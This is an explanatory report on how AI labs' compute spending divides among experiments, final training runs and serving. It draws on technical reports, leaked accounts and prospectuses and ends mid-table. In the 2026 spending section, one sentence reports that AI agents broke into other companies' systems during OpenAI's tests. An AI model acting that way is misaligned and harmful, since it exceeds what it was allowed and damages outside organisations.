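# How much of an AI lab's compute budget goes to research: separating experiments from final training runs and customer service

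## What a lab's compute bill pays for

Companies that build large AI models typically spend more on computing capacity, or compute, than on anything else. They use it for experiments on how to build better models, for the long training runs that produce the models they release, and for running the finished models for customers. Most of the figures they publish are totals that combine all three uses. People who study the pace of AI progress usually want the figure for experiments alone, because they are asking whether research speeds up more when a lab adds researchers or when it gives them more compute for experiments.

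A widely cited cost figure, $5.576 million for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 language model, covers only the final training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published when the model was released in December 2024, lists the chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that the training took. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million chip-hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

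Directly after giving this number, the engineers wrote that it leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or alters one part of a design to see how much that part contributes.) They gave no figure for the excluded work, so readers can't tell from the report whether it cost half as much as the final run or ten times as much.

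Academic papers occasionally list compute for both the runs they report and the runs they leave out. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on networks that send data through the same layers several times, lists about 3,700 chip-hours for its main set of runs and about 7,000 more for exploratory runs that the team left out of the paper. This is only loosely comparable to a company's spending, since the reported runs are themselves small comparisons and none of them made a product. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, also found that most R&D compute at three companies went to work other than final training runs.

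### Three uses, and the cases that fall between them

A final training run, which includes post-training, is the run that directly produced a released model. Development compute is all the compute a lab uses to make models, including the final training runs and all the work before and around them. Many sources call it R&D compute. Experiment compute is development compute minus the final training runs. Serving compute is used to run finished models for customers.

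Outsiders nearly always get experiment compute by this subtraction, so it holds a good deal besides experiments. Suppose a lab trains a very large model, dislikes the result and shelves it. The lab has spent as much as on a final training run, yet the whole sum lands in experiment compute, whether the researchers learned a lot from the run or almost nothing. A run that crashes beyond repair ends up in the same place. (DeepSeek had no such waste to report for V3: its engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved state.)

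Synthetic data, which is training material that one model writes for another, is harder to classify. Producing it means running a finished model, so the chips do the same work as in serving, but the purpose is development. V3 acquired part of its reasoning ability by distillation, which means learning from another model's output, in this case a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. DeepSeek's cost table has no row for training that R1 model. V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, presumably in part because the compute-intensive work was done in training the R1 model.

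Post-training is part of the final run by definition, but the experiments used to tune it are not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, gives an unusually concrete example. For supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model imitates worked examples, the developers tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about 36,900 chip-hours. If one of the four runs supplied the released model, a quarter of the total counts as the final training run and three quarters as experiments. The developers then merged saved versions of the model, so the actual division may be less clear.

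It is harder to work out what a single model cost than to split a whole company's compute over a year, because each experiment has to be assigned to a particular model. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to work out the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5. They found no clear rule for whether to include work on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models or failed experiments that changed nothing in GPT-5.

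Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving free users accounted for around $4 billion of the more than $8 billion that OpenAI spent on running models in 2025.

Internal use, where a lab runs its own models for its own staff and research, fits none of the three uses well. Anthropic's staff have its model Claude write code, run experiments and generate training data. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told US regulators that the value of this use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses (without stock awards) in April 2026. Customer prices include a margin, so the chips probably cost a good deal less than the staff did that month. When Claude debugs an experiment, the chips it runs on count as compute in the accounts, but Claude is doing a researcher's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in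 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore count AI systems that do research as labour and add them to the human staff.

### Where the accountants put it

The cost categories in company accounts do not match the uses of compute. Compute can appear under cost of revenue, which is what a company spends on delivering its product, under research and development, which covers making new products, or under sales and marketing, which covers finding customers.

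| Activity | Use of compute | Likely line in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Development | Research and development |
| Trial runs, failed runs, unreleased models, synthetic data | Development (experiments) | Research and development |
| Answers for paying customers | Serving | Cost of revenue |
| Answers for free users | Serving | Sales and marketing, or cost of revenue |
| Staff use of the lab's own models | Internal use | Research and development, at Anthropic |

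A lab can split one supplier's bill across all the expense lines. According to leaked accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft for 2025 came to $17.2 billion. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion as research and development, $6.047 billion as cost of revenue, $527 million as sales and marketing, and $42 million as administration.

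Outsiders rarely learn how a lab divides its compute bill. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it does not disclose how it divides that resource among training, research and serving, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the same chips serve customers by day and run experiments by night, the lab has to decide which category to charge for the idle time in between.

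The choice of accounting line distorts spending figures most visibly for free use. Press reports put OpenAI's sales and marketing spending at $300 million for 2024 and $2 billion for the first half of 2025 alone. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the later figure includes compute for free users and the earlier one does not. The leaked accounts only partly support this guess. Only $527 million of Microsoft's bill to OpenAI was recorded as sales and marketing in 2025, so either other suppliers ran most of the free traffic or much of its cost was recorded under another line.

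Anthropic's 2024 gross margin (the share of revenue left after server costs) was minus 94 percent for paying users only and minus 109 percent with free users included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Sales and marketing expense can't simply be used as a stand-in for the cost of free use. Anthropic's was $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, and Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that most of it went to cloud companies that resell Claude.

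The timing of charges can also distort a year's figure, even when the research is the same. A lab can expense a cost, which means charging all of it to the period when the money is spent, or amortise it, which means spreading it over the period when the asset is useful. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on final training runs in one year, then $3 billion on final runs and $6 billion on experiments in the next. If it expenses everything, final runs make up a third of the second year's $9 billion. If it amortises final runs evenly over two years, the second year is charged half of each year's spending on them, or $2 billion in total, and their share falls to a quarter.

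Amortisation may also move a cost to a different line, since companies that treat software as an asset tend to charge its amortisation to cost of revenue. Anthropic keeps model development in research and development. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a finance newsletter's reading of the prospectus, questions how comparable the resulting gross margin is, because models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of the last three months' revenue. Moving half of research and development into cost of revenue, an arbitrary fraction chosen by the newsletter, would cut the gross margin for the first half of 2026 from about 85 percent to about 55.5 percent. Amortising would shift rather little cost from one year to the next, though, because models are replaced so quickly. GPT-5, for example, was OpenAI's leading model for about four months.

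Anthropic recognises the expense of contracted compute as it becomes available, so a quarter's bill can include chips that are not yet in use.

### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

Researchers size training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. To get from there to money, Denain and Wu use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

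Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek published both its chip-hours and the figures needed to estimate its total operations. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about 35 percent of the H800's peak in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, or about 17 percent of its peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast and which DeepSeek used for part of the work.

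*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that the same run took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $2.9 million. The chip-hours are within about a tenth of DeepSeek's own count. The cost is only about half of DeepSeek's figure, mostly because it works out to roughly $1.16 per chip-hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2.

Price and utilisation both differ between uses, and these differences change the shares, whereas a uniform error in price would not. Denain and Wu expect experiments to run at lower utilisation than final runs because chips wait between jobs, jobs fail and people stop to debug. If final runs take 10 percent of a lab's development spending and achieve twice the utilisation of everything else, then at equal prices per chip-hour they use 10 percent of the chip-hours but perform 18 percent of the FLOP.

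Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model makes attempts and learns from their scores, needs more chip-hours than pre-training for the same amount of computation, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, which they do inefficiently. The degree of inefficiency is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilisation in the main text of their article and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. Anthropic pays more per unit for compute it buys at short notice, according to Tom's Hardware, so if a lab rents extra chips to handle a rush of customers, serving will take up a larger share of its compute spending than of its chip-hours.

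### Researchers, experiments and sigma

Economists who study AI progress treat research output as a function of two inputs, the labour of researchers and the compute they experiment with. Serving compute has no place in that function. The usual form, with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and Y is research output. Sigma (σ), the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by one percent. Above 1 the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below 1 they are complements.

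Suppose a lab starts with one unit of researchers, one unit of compute and an output of 1, then quadruples its researchers while its compute stays fixed. Output rises to 2.25 if sigma is 2 (substitutes) and to 1.6 if sigma is 0.5 (complements). With a hundred times the original researchers, output reaches about 30 if sigma is 2, but only 1.98 if sigma is 0.5, and in that case it can never pass 2 however many people the lab hires. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to AI systems that take over research. A sigma of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, would cap the speed-up at roughly six times today's pace, while a sigma of about 0.83 would allow 32 times. Forethought suspects that AI research is less constrained than manufacturing.

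Researchers can estimate sigma, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from how a lab's labour share (staff cost divided by staff plus compute cost) responds to prices. Suppose a lab spends equally on staff and compute, and the price of compute then halves relative to wages. If sigma is 2, the lab buys so much more compute that the labour share falls from a half to a third. If sigma is 0.5, the labour share rises to about 59 percent. Whitfill and Wu use this method, but they have no data on experiments, and one version of their model gives a sigma above 1 while the other gives a sigma below 1.

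Calculating labour's share of spending correctly requires counting the right compute. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on staff, $2 billion on experiments, $1 billion on final training runs and $5 billion on serving customers. Labour's share is 50 percent if only experiments count as compute, 40 percent if final training runs are added, and 20 percent if serving is also included.

The binding input is the one whose increase would raise research output most. For the lab that quadrupled its researchers, the binding input depends on sigma, even with the same staff and chips. If sigma is 0.5, 10 percent more compute would raise output by about 8 percent and 10 percent more researchers would raise it by about 2 percent, so compute binds. If sigma is 2, the same increases would raise output by about 3 percent and 7 percent, so researchers bind.

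Research progress may depend on the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run rather than on its raw compute. Each such experiment uses a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest current training run, so it needs more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version measures this number by dividing experiment compute by training compute, which puts the split between them into the function. A lab that devotes half its development compute to experiments could run one full-size trial for every final run, and a lab that devotes nine tenths could run nine. Forethought doubts that such experiments have been the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell, but by Forethought's reading, algorithmic progress did not slow as a result.

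## OpenAI: press figures for 2024 and leaked accounts for 2025

OpenAI does not publish how it divides its compute between experiments, final training runs and serving customers. But in September 2024 it gave investors documents with separate dollar figures for training, research and inference (running finished models), and journalists saw them. Epoch AI compared those figures with its own estimates of what OpenAI's released models cost to train. Based on Epoch's inputs, final training runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024.

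### From the press figures to $5 billion

According to The Information and The New York Times, OpenAI's compute for 2024 came to $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research figure amortised over "multiple years". The $1 billion is therefore one year's slice of a larger bill, and working back to the bill requires the number of slices, which the press reports did not give. Epoch guessed two years, which turns $1 billion into $2 billion:

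development compute = $3 billion + (2 × $1 billion) = $5 billion

all compute = $5 billion + $1.8 billion = $6.8 billion, or about $7 billion

OpenAI paid these sums to rent computing power from cloud companies. It owned very few chips in 2024, so the rent covers nearly all the compute it used. Epoch combined training and research into one total because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes between them.

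### What GPT-4.5 cost to train

GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI released in February 2025, almost certainly had the most expensive final training run of the period. Epoch estimates the FLOP for most models and converts them to dollars, but it had better evidence about the chips used for GPT-4.5. It therefore multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent per chip.

Epoch put the number of chips at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, since training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. For the price it took $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, around a typical market rate of $2. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives

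40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 chips × 165 days × 24 hours × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion

The geometric midpoint of the range (the square root of its two ends multiplied together) is about $390 million, or about 185 million chip-hours. That is about 66 times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3.

The range from $130 million to $1.2 billion seems to overstate Epoch's uncertainty. Each low end is a 10th percentile, so Epoch sees a one in ten chance of a lower value. If the errors in the chips, the days and the price are independent, the chance that all three values fall below their low ends is one in a thousand. Combining the three ranges, with errors treated as independent and proportional, gives an 80 percent range of about $205 million to $750 million.

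### The rest of the released models

Epoch then added the other models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. It gave each a range of FLOP and applied standard assumptions about utilisation and price. The costs in the table assume 25 percent utilisation of an H100's 16-bit peak and $2 per chip-hour, so they won't match Epoch's own model exactly.

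| Models | Epoch's range | Geometric midpoint | Approximate cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of 2024 | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $7 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million |
| Five reasoning models (o1, o3 and variants) | 1 to 30% of the base model's compute, each | 5.5% | $9 million together |
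| GPT-4o versions for images, computer use and search | 1 to 100% of GPT-4o's compute, each | 10% | $15 million together |

These models add about $100 million to GPT-4.5's $390 million, which brings the cost of final training runs to about $500 million, or 10 percent of the $5 billion spent on development compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for nearly four fifths of the final-run cost.

The cost estimate for the reasoning models is the one most likely to be too low, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. But if utilisation were 5 percent instead of 25 percent, these models would cost $45 million instead of $9 million, and the share of final runs would rise by less than one percentage point. An error in GPT-4.5's cost would matter much more, since a cost of $750 million would raise the share to about 17 percent.

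A harsher test sets all of Epoch's ranges to their upper ends at once, with $3 per chip-hour throughout and utilisation still at 25 percent. Final runs would then cost about $2.4 billion, which is just under half of development compute and less than the $3 billion that OpenAI called training.

OpenAI's "training" line must therefore include about $2.5 billion of spending on things other than final runs if we take the midpoint of each range, or about $600 million if we take the upper end. Epoch mentions "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final one. Abandoned models and models released later probably account for some of the rest. Whitfill and Wu use the 1 to 3 ratio of research to training spending, but on Epoch's figures the ratio of experiments to final runs is about 9 to 1.

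### How far the errors could move the result

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024, which leaked in 2026, list $7.81 billion of research and development spending. If $5 billion of that went to compute, $2.8 billion was left for staff, data and other costs. The $5 billion figure is therefore plausible, but the accounts don't confirm it.

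The $1.8 billion figure for serving matches the audited accounts less closely. Epoch thought it plausible because it implied a margin of about 50 percent on OpenAI's $3.7 billion of revenue, but the audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, a margin of only 28 percent. Some of the extra $850 million may be payment fees, support staff or other costs that aren't compute. If all of it were serving compute, development would account for 65 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending instead of 74 percent. Final training runs would still make up 10 percent of development compute.

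Epoch's guess about amortisation does affect that share, though not by much:

| Amortisation period | Development compute | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $4 billion | 12.5% |
| Two years | $5 billion | 10% |
| Four years | $7 billion | 7% |

Multiplying the charge by the number of years is also correct only if the whole charge comes from 2024 spending. If OpenAI began amortising research compute in 2023, part of the $1 billion would come from that year's spending. If it used a two-year schedule and spent half as much in 2023 as in 2024, a $1 billion charge would mean 2024 spending of $1.33 billion, not $2 billion, and final runs would take 11.5 percent of development compute.

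Sorting models by release date causes a different kind of error, because OpenAI doesn't always release a model in the year it pays for the training. If OpenAI spent $300 million in late 2024 on a final run for a model that it released the following summer, Epoch's method counts the $300 million as experiments. Correcting for such a run would raise the share of final runs from 10 to 16 percent. The method can also overstate that share, because OpenAI may have trained part of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, with compute it paid for in 2023. Epoch counts models released in a window that starts and ends three months later than the calendar year, and calls this a rough heuristic.

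The $1.8 billion presumably also excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch considers this spending significant but probably smaller than OpenAI's own. It would count as serving in a worldwide comparison of the compute used to run OpenAI's models with the compute used to develop them, but it doesn't affect how OpenAI's own development budget is divided.

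None of these errors is nearly large enough to make final runs the majority of OpenAI's development compute. But their share could well be 7 percent or 17 percent, so any estimate based on the size of final runs, such as the number of near-frontier experiments OpenAI had the compute to run, would be uncertain by more than a factor of two.

### A smaller final run in a more expensive year

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but its total development, including experiments, likely took more, according to Epoch AI. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, the latter based on projections reported by The Information.

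Until recently, Epoch explains, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found that they could make post-training more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Tripling the small post-training budget then helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training budget. By Epoch's rough estimate, the new techniques let a lab get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

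Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would do as well. (The $200 million, which stands for GPT-4.5, is only about half the midpoint of Epoch's other estimate. In a footnote Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million, which fits the midpoint better.)

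This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch's answer is that scaling up post-training takes high-quality data, which is slow to collect, and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So Epoch thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

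If Epoch is right, a shortage of compute for experiments helped limit the size of the model OpenAI could build, which would be evidence that compute was the binding input. But Epoch also names time and training data as limits, and more staff might have eased both. Its account is an outside reconstruction, not based on any statement by OpenAI about its reasons.

The episode shows that it is risky to estimate experiment compute as a fixed multiple of final training runs. Applying the 9 to 1 ratio of 2024 to the cheaper flagship of 2025 would have suggested that OpenAI was cutting back on experiments, when its development budget was growing by about 80 percent. With four-year amortisation, the 2024 figure would be $7 billion, so the budget would still have grown. If all the final runs of 2025 cost the same $500 million as those of 2024, they would make up less than 6 percent of a $9 billion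 budget.

Epoch expected final runs to grow. Once post-training makes up a large part of the whole run, tripling it takes nearly as much extra compute as tripling the whole run, so labs can no longer get large gains by adding a little compute. In September 2025, Epoch thought this would happen within little more than a year, and that the next flagship would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

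### The audited accounts for 2025

In June 2026, Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry's finances, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. The Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026) gave matching figures, which people familiar with the matter had confirmed.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
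| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 times |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 times |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 times |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7 times |

OpenAI's loss from operations was $20.92 billion. The net loss of $38.5 billion, which headlines focused on, is a poor guide to compute spending because it includes a $41.55 billion paper loss from revaluing investors' rights when OpenAI became a for-profit company. Other adjustments partly offset that paper loss.

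Zitron's older figures for OpenAI deserve more caution than the audited ones. He put its revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.27 billion, while Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025), in *OpenAI's First Half Results*, reported about $4.3 billion from disclosures to shareholders. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post on the leak, points out that the audited accounts contradict his figure. If he had been right, OpenAI would have had to earn $10.8 billion in the second half of the year to match those accounts. The discrepancy also makes Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* a weaker check on serving costs.

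OpenAI's research and development line, $19.18 billion, is an upper limit on its spending on development compute in 2025, provided it booked all such compute there. A lower limit is the $10.59 billion of its Microsoft bill that OpenAI charged to research and development, 55 percent of that line. Zitron believes this amount most likely represents the cost of training models. If he is right that it is all compute, it must cover experiments as well as final runs, and OpenAI spent more with Microsoft alone than the $9 billion in Epoch's projection.

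The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since OpenAI also rented chips from other companies. Sevilla and colleagues assume that 40 percent of OpenAI's compute went to inference. They estimate that inference cost more than $8 billion in 2025, which implies at least $12 billion for development. Serving took a similar share of the Microsoft bill, 38 percent, if the amounts under cost of revenue and marketing paid for serving. The rest of the research and development line, perhaps $7 billion, would be staff pay, data and other costs.

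Zitron had previously doubted that compute made up so much of OpenAI's research and development spending. After The Information reported $6.7 billion of such spending for the first half of 2025, he argued in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* that training alone couldn't explain the sum, because OpenAI would have had to fit six months' worth of training into three. He thought staff, marketing, data and inference were more likely explanations. The Microsoft bill he later published makes that view hard to maintain, at least for the year as a whole. Subtracting the first-half figure from the audited total leaves about $12.5 billion for the second half, so the spending was speeding up.

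Serving costs are harder to determine from the accounts because of free users. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion, which is $900 million more than the audited cost of revenue. Both figures can be right only if OpenAI recorded some inference elsewhere. Sacra also gives a gross margin of 33 percent, whereas the audited figures give 43 percent. At 33 percent, the cost of delivering the product would have been about $8.8 billion, so this margin probably accounts for the cost of some free use that the audited cost of revenue leaves out. PitchBook (2026) estimates that serving 910 million nonpaying users cost about $2.9 billion, and treats that cost as included in the 33 percent margin.

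The audited accounts also weaken the suggestion by Sevilla and colleagues that OpenAI began to include compute for free users in sales and marketing in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues relied on a press figure of $300 million for sales and marketing in 2024, but the audited figure is $1.11 billion. Part of the jump in 2025 may therefore come from a 2024 figure that was too low or that left out stock pay.

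The leaked accounts give less detail on how development compute was divided than the 2024 investor documents did. Zitron's figures don't separate staff from compute within research and development, or final runs from experiments. When OpenAI's researchers use its models in their own work, the cost could be included in either research and development or cost of revenue. An estimate for 2025 like Epoch's for 2024 would need an outside count of that year's final runs and a more precise compute figure than a range of $10.6 billion to $19.2 billion.

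### Spending in 2026

The figures for 2026 come from documents that OpenAI gave to shareholders and investors, by way of the press. They are unaudited.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives a first-quarter operating loss of $9.3 billion, so total costs were about $15 billion. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on the same documents, lists $8.6 billion for research and development and $3.5 billion for cost of revenue, mostly inference. Research and development was thus 57 percent of costs, almost exactly its share in 2025. Stock pay across the company was more than $2.3 billion. Even if all $2.3 billion had gone to research staff, $6.3 billion of the research and development spending would remain for development compute, salaries and data.

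In the second quarter revenue reached $6.7 billion, according to Jin and Driebusch, in *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*. CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) puts the operating loss at $12.3 billion with stock pay included. For the third quarter, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives revenue of about $10 billion. The adjusted loss in its headline excludes stock pay, which was another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With stock pay added back, the three quarters compare as follows:

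| Billions of dollars, 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Implied total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | about 13.5 | about 23.5 |

OpenAI's costs for nine months thus came to about $57 billion, against $34 billion for the whole of 2025. The press reports on the second and third quarters don't break down the costs, and the split may have changed since the first quarter. OpenAI released new models in July and sales rose by almost half in the third quarter, which would push up serving costs. Over the summer it paused the development of some new models after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. The pause may not have reduced the cloud bill. If OpenAI kept paying for chips reserved for training, their cost would probably still appear under research and development, and an outsider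 would count it as experiment compute even though nobody was running experiments on them.

OpenAI's longer forecasts use the same broad categories as its 2024 documents. *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) reports that the company expects to spend $665 billion on running and training its models through 2030. The Decoder puts training at nearly $440 billion, or about two thirds of the total. If OpenAI still defines "training" as broadly as it did in 2024, most of the $440 billion could go to experiments.

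In June 2026 OpenAI expected its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash coming in, to be $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By 1 December it expected $45 billion and $40 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Cash burn depends on revenue as much as on spending, so the $20 billion increase for 2026 doesn't show that OpenAI expected to spend that much more on compute, let alone on experiments.

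OpenAI's IPO prospectus might clarify some of these figures, but the company filed its draft confidentially in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI has since postponed the offering until 2027, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

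## MiniMax and Z.ai: what two Hong Kong prospectuses reveal

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which required them to publish detailed accounts. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, earns most of its revenue from consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo and the chat app Talkie. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, started at Tsinghua University and sells its GLM language models mainly to businesses and public bodies. Both are small compared with OpenAI. MiniMax sought up to $540 million in its listing (Caixin, *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush*, 2026), and Z.ai sought up to $640 million (Caixin, *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO*, 2025).

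These accounts are better evidence than the press figures for OpenAI's 2024 budget. Those figures were partly projections, and Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. In its draft prospectus, MiniMax charges training, fine-tuning and experiments to research and development, and reports the cloud bill for this work on a separate line. That line covers the training of foundation models, experiments on architecture, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes, which is roughly what development compute means. The cloud bill for serving appears under cost of sales. Ernst & Young audited the underlying statements, according to MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information*.

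Both companies have also published most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the FLOP of many final runs from the models themselves. For GPT-4.5, by contrast, Epoch had to work from satellite images of a data centre. Neither company gives the cost of its final runs, though, so experiment compute still has to be estimated by subtraction.

### How Denain and Wu priced the final runs

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over twelve months to the models it released in a twelve-month period starting one quarter later, as Epoch had done for OpenAI. For MiniMax, they matched spending from October 2024 to September 2025 to models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they matched spending from July 2024 to June 2025 to models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

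Z.ai released GLM-4.6 in September 2025, and some of its training probably took place after June. That later training would be counted in the final runs but not in the spending they are compared with, so the final runs' share would look too high.

The FLOP counts come mostly from Epoch's database of AI models. To convert them into dollars, Denain and Wu assume that the companies trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour works out as follows:

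10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 1.12 million chip-hours

1.12 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $2.2 million

Nobody outside the companies knows the true utilisation or price, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeats the calculation 50,000 times, drawing new values at random from plausible ranges each time, and the spread of the results measures the uncertainty. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 15 and 35 percent for utilisation in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour for the price. Under these assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an 80 percent chance of costing between about $1.5 million and $4.5 million.

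Each round of the simulation draws one utilisation and one price at random and applies them to all the models. If each model had its own draw, high and low values would partly cancel out, making the final range too narrow. Using the same price makes sense because a company probably rents most of its chips on similar terms. Using the same utilisation is less clearly right, since it can differ between a language model and a video model.

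An error in the assumed price changes the share here, because that price is used only to estimate the cost of the final runs, while the total is what the company actually paid. MiniMax's published share of 22.6 percent corresponds to roughly $2.12 per chip-hour, the midpoint of the range. If MiniMax paid $3, the same chip-hours would make up about 32 percent of its bill, and at $1.50, about 16 percent.

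### MiniMax and its video model

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6 percent of development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. They put development compute at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai.

The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video generation model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax has published too little about the model for a precise estimate of its training FLOP. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $51 million. The $18 million is about 40 percent of what they think MiniMax spent on all its final runs for 2025. To support the estimate, they point out that Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of the company's revenue and that labs tend to spend more on training the models that matter most commercially. This is a loose check, since a lab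 can spend a lot on a model that earns little in its first year.

Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but left all the development work on Hailuo in the denominator. If a third of MiniMax's development compute went to Hailuo, the remaining final runs would make up about 18 percent of the remaining development compute.

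The prospectus also makes it possible to check the $141 million:

| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
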